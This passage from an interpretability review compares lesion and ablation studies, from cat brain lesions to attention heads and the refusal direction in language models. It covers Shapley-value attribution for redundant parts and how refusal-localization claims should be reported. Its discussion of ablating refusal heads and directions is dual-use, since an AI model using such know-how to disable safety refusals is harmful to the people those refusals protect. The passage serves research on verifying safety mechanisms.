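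Finally, the signal should be visible before the part acts on it. The resistor fails this test. Qwen2.5-Coder passes it, since the logit lens showed a strong "yes" in the late layers before the final drop. Failing to find a signal is less informative than finding one, because the lens can miss a signal that is there.

The seven tests don't all rule out the same alternatives. Random removals guard against noise and luck. Only the tests of response, direct action and dose do much to separate a suppressor from a competitor, because a right answer can be visible midway through a model and then be outweighed by a stronger answer that did nothing to weaken it. None of the tests can detect a shift in criterion, because that requires measuring hit and false-alarm rates separately.

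### The eight cases compared

The table applies the tests to each of the eight cases. "Not tested" means the main study didn't include the test, and a dash means the experiments discussed earlier don't settle the question.

| Case | Responds to signal | Opposes it directly | Grows with dose | Random or control removals fail | Costs elsewhere | Suppression returns when restored | Signal visible upstream |
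|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second brain lesion in cats | – | partly | mixed | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Frontal damage or disruption | partly | – | no | mixed | mixed | – | – |
| L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | mostly | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Heads that copy wrong labels | no | unclear | – | mostly | slight | – | partly |
| Removed layers and weight components | – | – | – | mixed | yes | – | partly |
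| Refusal direction, harmful requests | to harm | – | for refusal | – | slight | for refusal | partly |
| Heads that lower refusal | not tested | by probe only | not tested | not tested | not tested | – | partly |
| Refusal direction, injected concepts | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | in other models |

The cats' entry for dose is "mixed" because small lesions of the right substantia nigra worked and large ones didn't. Their entry for direct action is "partly" because of the drug that blocked inhibition in the left colliculus.

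The entries for harmful requests depend on what the refusal direction is supposed to suppress. It clearly controls refusing. The most important test of whether it suppresses an *answer* is whether it lowers the answer's own logit, and there is no result for that test.

The heads that lower refusal in reasoning models still need the most tests, but several of these would be easy to run because Yin and colleagues already had the altered models.

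### When each part backs up the other

The tests so far assume that a part's effect doesn't depend on other parts, which is wrong when parts interact. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either is enough to make it refuse harmful requests.

| Heads in place | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

Heads A and B together account for 80 points of refusal, but removing either one alone changes nothing. An experimenter who removes them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing more heads one at a time wouldn't correct this mistake.

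Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, warn against relying only on removals, since redundant parts can look as if they do nothing. They trained a small transformer to label an image by matching it to one of two labeled examples. The network had eight attention heads in its second layer and was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about one point, and removing any of the others made almost no difference. But when the researchers switched off every head in that layer except the strongest, the network still got 98% right.

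The problem also arises outside transformers. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that researchers need to combine lesions to understand even simple neural systems. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues raise the same concern about switching off genes one at a time.

Interactions between parts can also produce gains, as Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a tiny network to play the game Space Invaders, then removed its neurons and connections singly and in combination. The intact network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play.

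Removing the connection from output neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single removal. This neuron stood for "do nothing". An input excited it, and the connection to itself inhibited it. Without that inhibition, the neuron became so active that the network kept doing nothing and got shot. Cutting only the connection from the input had no effect, but when both connections were cut, the network played normally again.

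This is a Sprague effect in a network small enough to trace completely. The part whose removal rescued the network had been exciting a rival action. The suppressor was the connection whose loss caused the original problem. So even when removing a second part reliably restores a lost ability, that part may not have been inhibiting it.

Removing one element at a time gave a different list of obstacles. Neuron 4 and neuron −5 looked like hindrances because removing either one raised the score, while the input that could freeze the whole network looked harmless.

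### Sharing the credit

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed a way to divide credit between interacting parts. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to share out the proceeds of a joint effort. Start with every part removed and put the parts back one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Then do the same for every other possible order:

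Shapley value of a part = average change in score when that part is added, over all orders

In the refusal example, heads A and B can be added in two orders. In either order, the first head added raises the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, and the second adds nothing. Each head's Shapley value is therefore (80 + 0)/2 = 40 points. The two values add up to the whole effect, and both are above zero.

A simplified Space Invaders network scores 150 when the input is connected without the inhibitory loop, and 300 in every other case.

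input: (−150 + 0) / 2 = −75

loop: (0 + 150) / 2 = +75

Adding the input before the loop lowers performance by 150 points, but adding it after the loop has no effect. Removing the input from the intact network would therefore have given the input a score of zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network, where the loop had a high positive value and the input had a large negative one.

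An average can hide the reason for a value, so they also measured how pairs of parts interact:

interaction = value of the pair together − value of A without B − value of B without A

For the two refusal heads this is 80 − 80 − 80 = −80, and a negative result means the parts duplicate each other. For the input and the loop it is 0 − (−150) − 0 = +150, because the loop prevents the harm the input would do alone. Fakhar and Hilgetag then say a Sprague effect occurs when one part lowers performance if a certain other part is missing but raises it if that other part is present. (Their plain-language summary swaps the two conditions, but the formula is clear.) This is close to the balance account of the cats, in which inhibition from the right did no harm until the left cortex was gone.

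A negative Shapley value still doesn't identify a suppressor, since the input has one because it excites the wrong action. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that the values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They used the values to choose which connections to examine, then found the mechanism by recording the neurons' activity during play.

The method also requires many measurements. A network with *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations, so two heads need four measurements, but 20 need over a million. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders instead of testing every combination. Researchers who study patients can't choose the combinations. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) used data from 148 people with recent strokes and divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which makes 256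 combinations per side. The data included 77 patterns of damage for the left side and 72 for the right, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the scores for all 256. Most of the combinations used to calculate their Shapley values therefore had a predicted score but no matching patient.

Zavaglia and colleagues suggest that sampling works for networks of up to about 100 parts. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Researchers can reduce the number of parts by grouping them. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values for whole layers of language models, training a small network to predict how much damage each combination of removals would do. They found that the ranking of middle layers changed considerably once other layers were missing. In one example, removing the two layers that did the least harm individually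 gave a perplexity of 15.45, only slightly worse than the 15.43 from removing a different pair.

The method was often better than simpler ones at choosing which layers to delete. With 12 layers removed from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on one collection of text was 38, compared with 58 for the best rival method. On the same text with Llama-3-8B, though, it was 305, compared with 127 for the rival, so the estimates aren't reliable for every number of layers removed.

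These averages can also mislead about how an intact model works. When parts are added in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given part goes in. A language model in that state may produce only nonsense, and a head's effect on that output is weak evidence of what it does in normal use. To test a claim about inhibition, it is probably better to remove a few small, well-chosen sets of parts from the intact model, such as the candidate and its likely backups, than to average over many badly damaged models.

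### What to report about refusal

Researchers who say they have located refusal may mean only that some part or direction controls whether the model refuses, or they may mean that it suppresses an answer the model would otherwise give. They should specify which they mean, because the second, stronger claim needs additional evidence.

To judge the modest claim, readers need to know what the researchers removed, what they put in its place, and whether another replacement value gives the same result. They also need to know how many candidates the researchers tried and how the chosen one did on requests not used to choose it. The researchers should report several random removals, matched for size and layer, beside the main result.

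Researchers should measure refusal rates separately for at least three kinds of requests: harmful ones, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The number of requests matters because a model that wrongly refuses none of 100 harmless requests could still have a true false-refusal rate of about 3%. Researchers should also count incoherent output separately and test the altered model on ordinary text and some long tasks.

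To support the stronger claim, researchers need to look for the answer's content inside the model during an actual refusal and show that the supposed suppressor weakens it. For either claim, they should measure refusal differently from how they did when choosing the part.

Much the same applies to other inhibitions that matter for safety, such as a model's tendency to deny that anyone has altered its activations. For that denial, trials without an injection and unrelated questions whose answer is clearly no serve the same purpose as harmless requests.

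Even if no single head is necessary for refusal, two heads may each be able to produce it alone. Before concluding that refusal has no particular location, or that a removal has permanently disabled it, researchers should test the likely backups together and report which combinations they tried.
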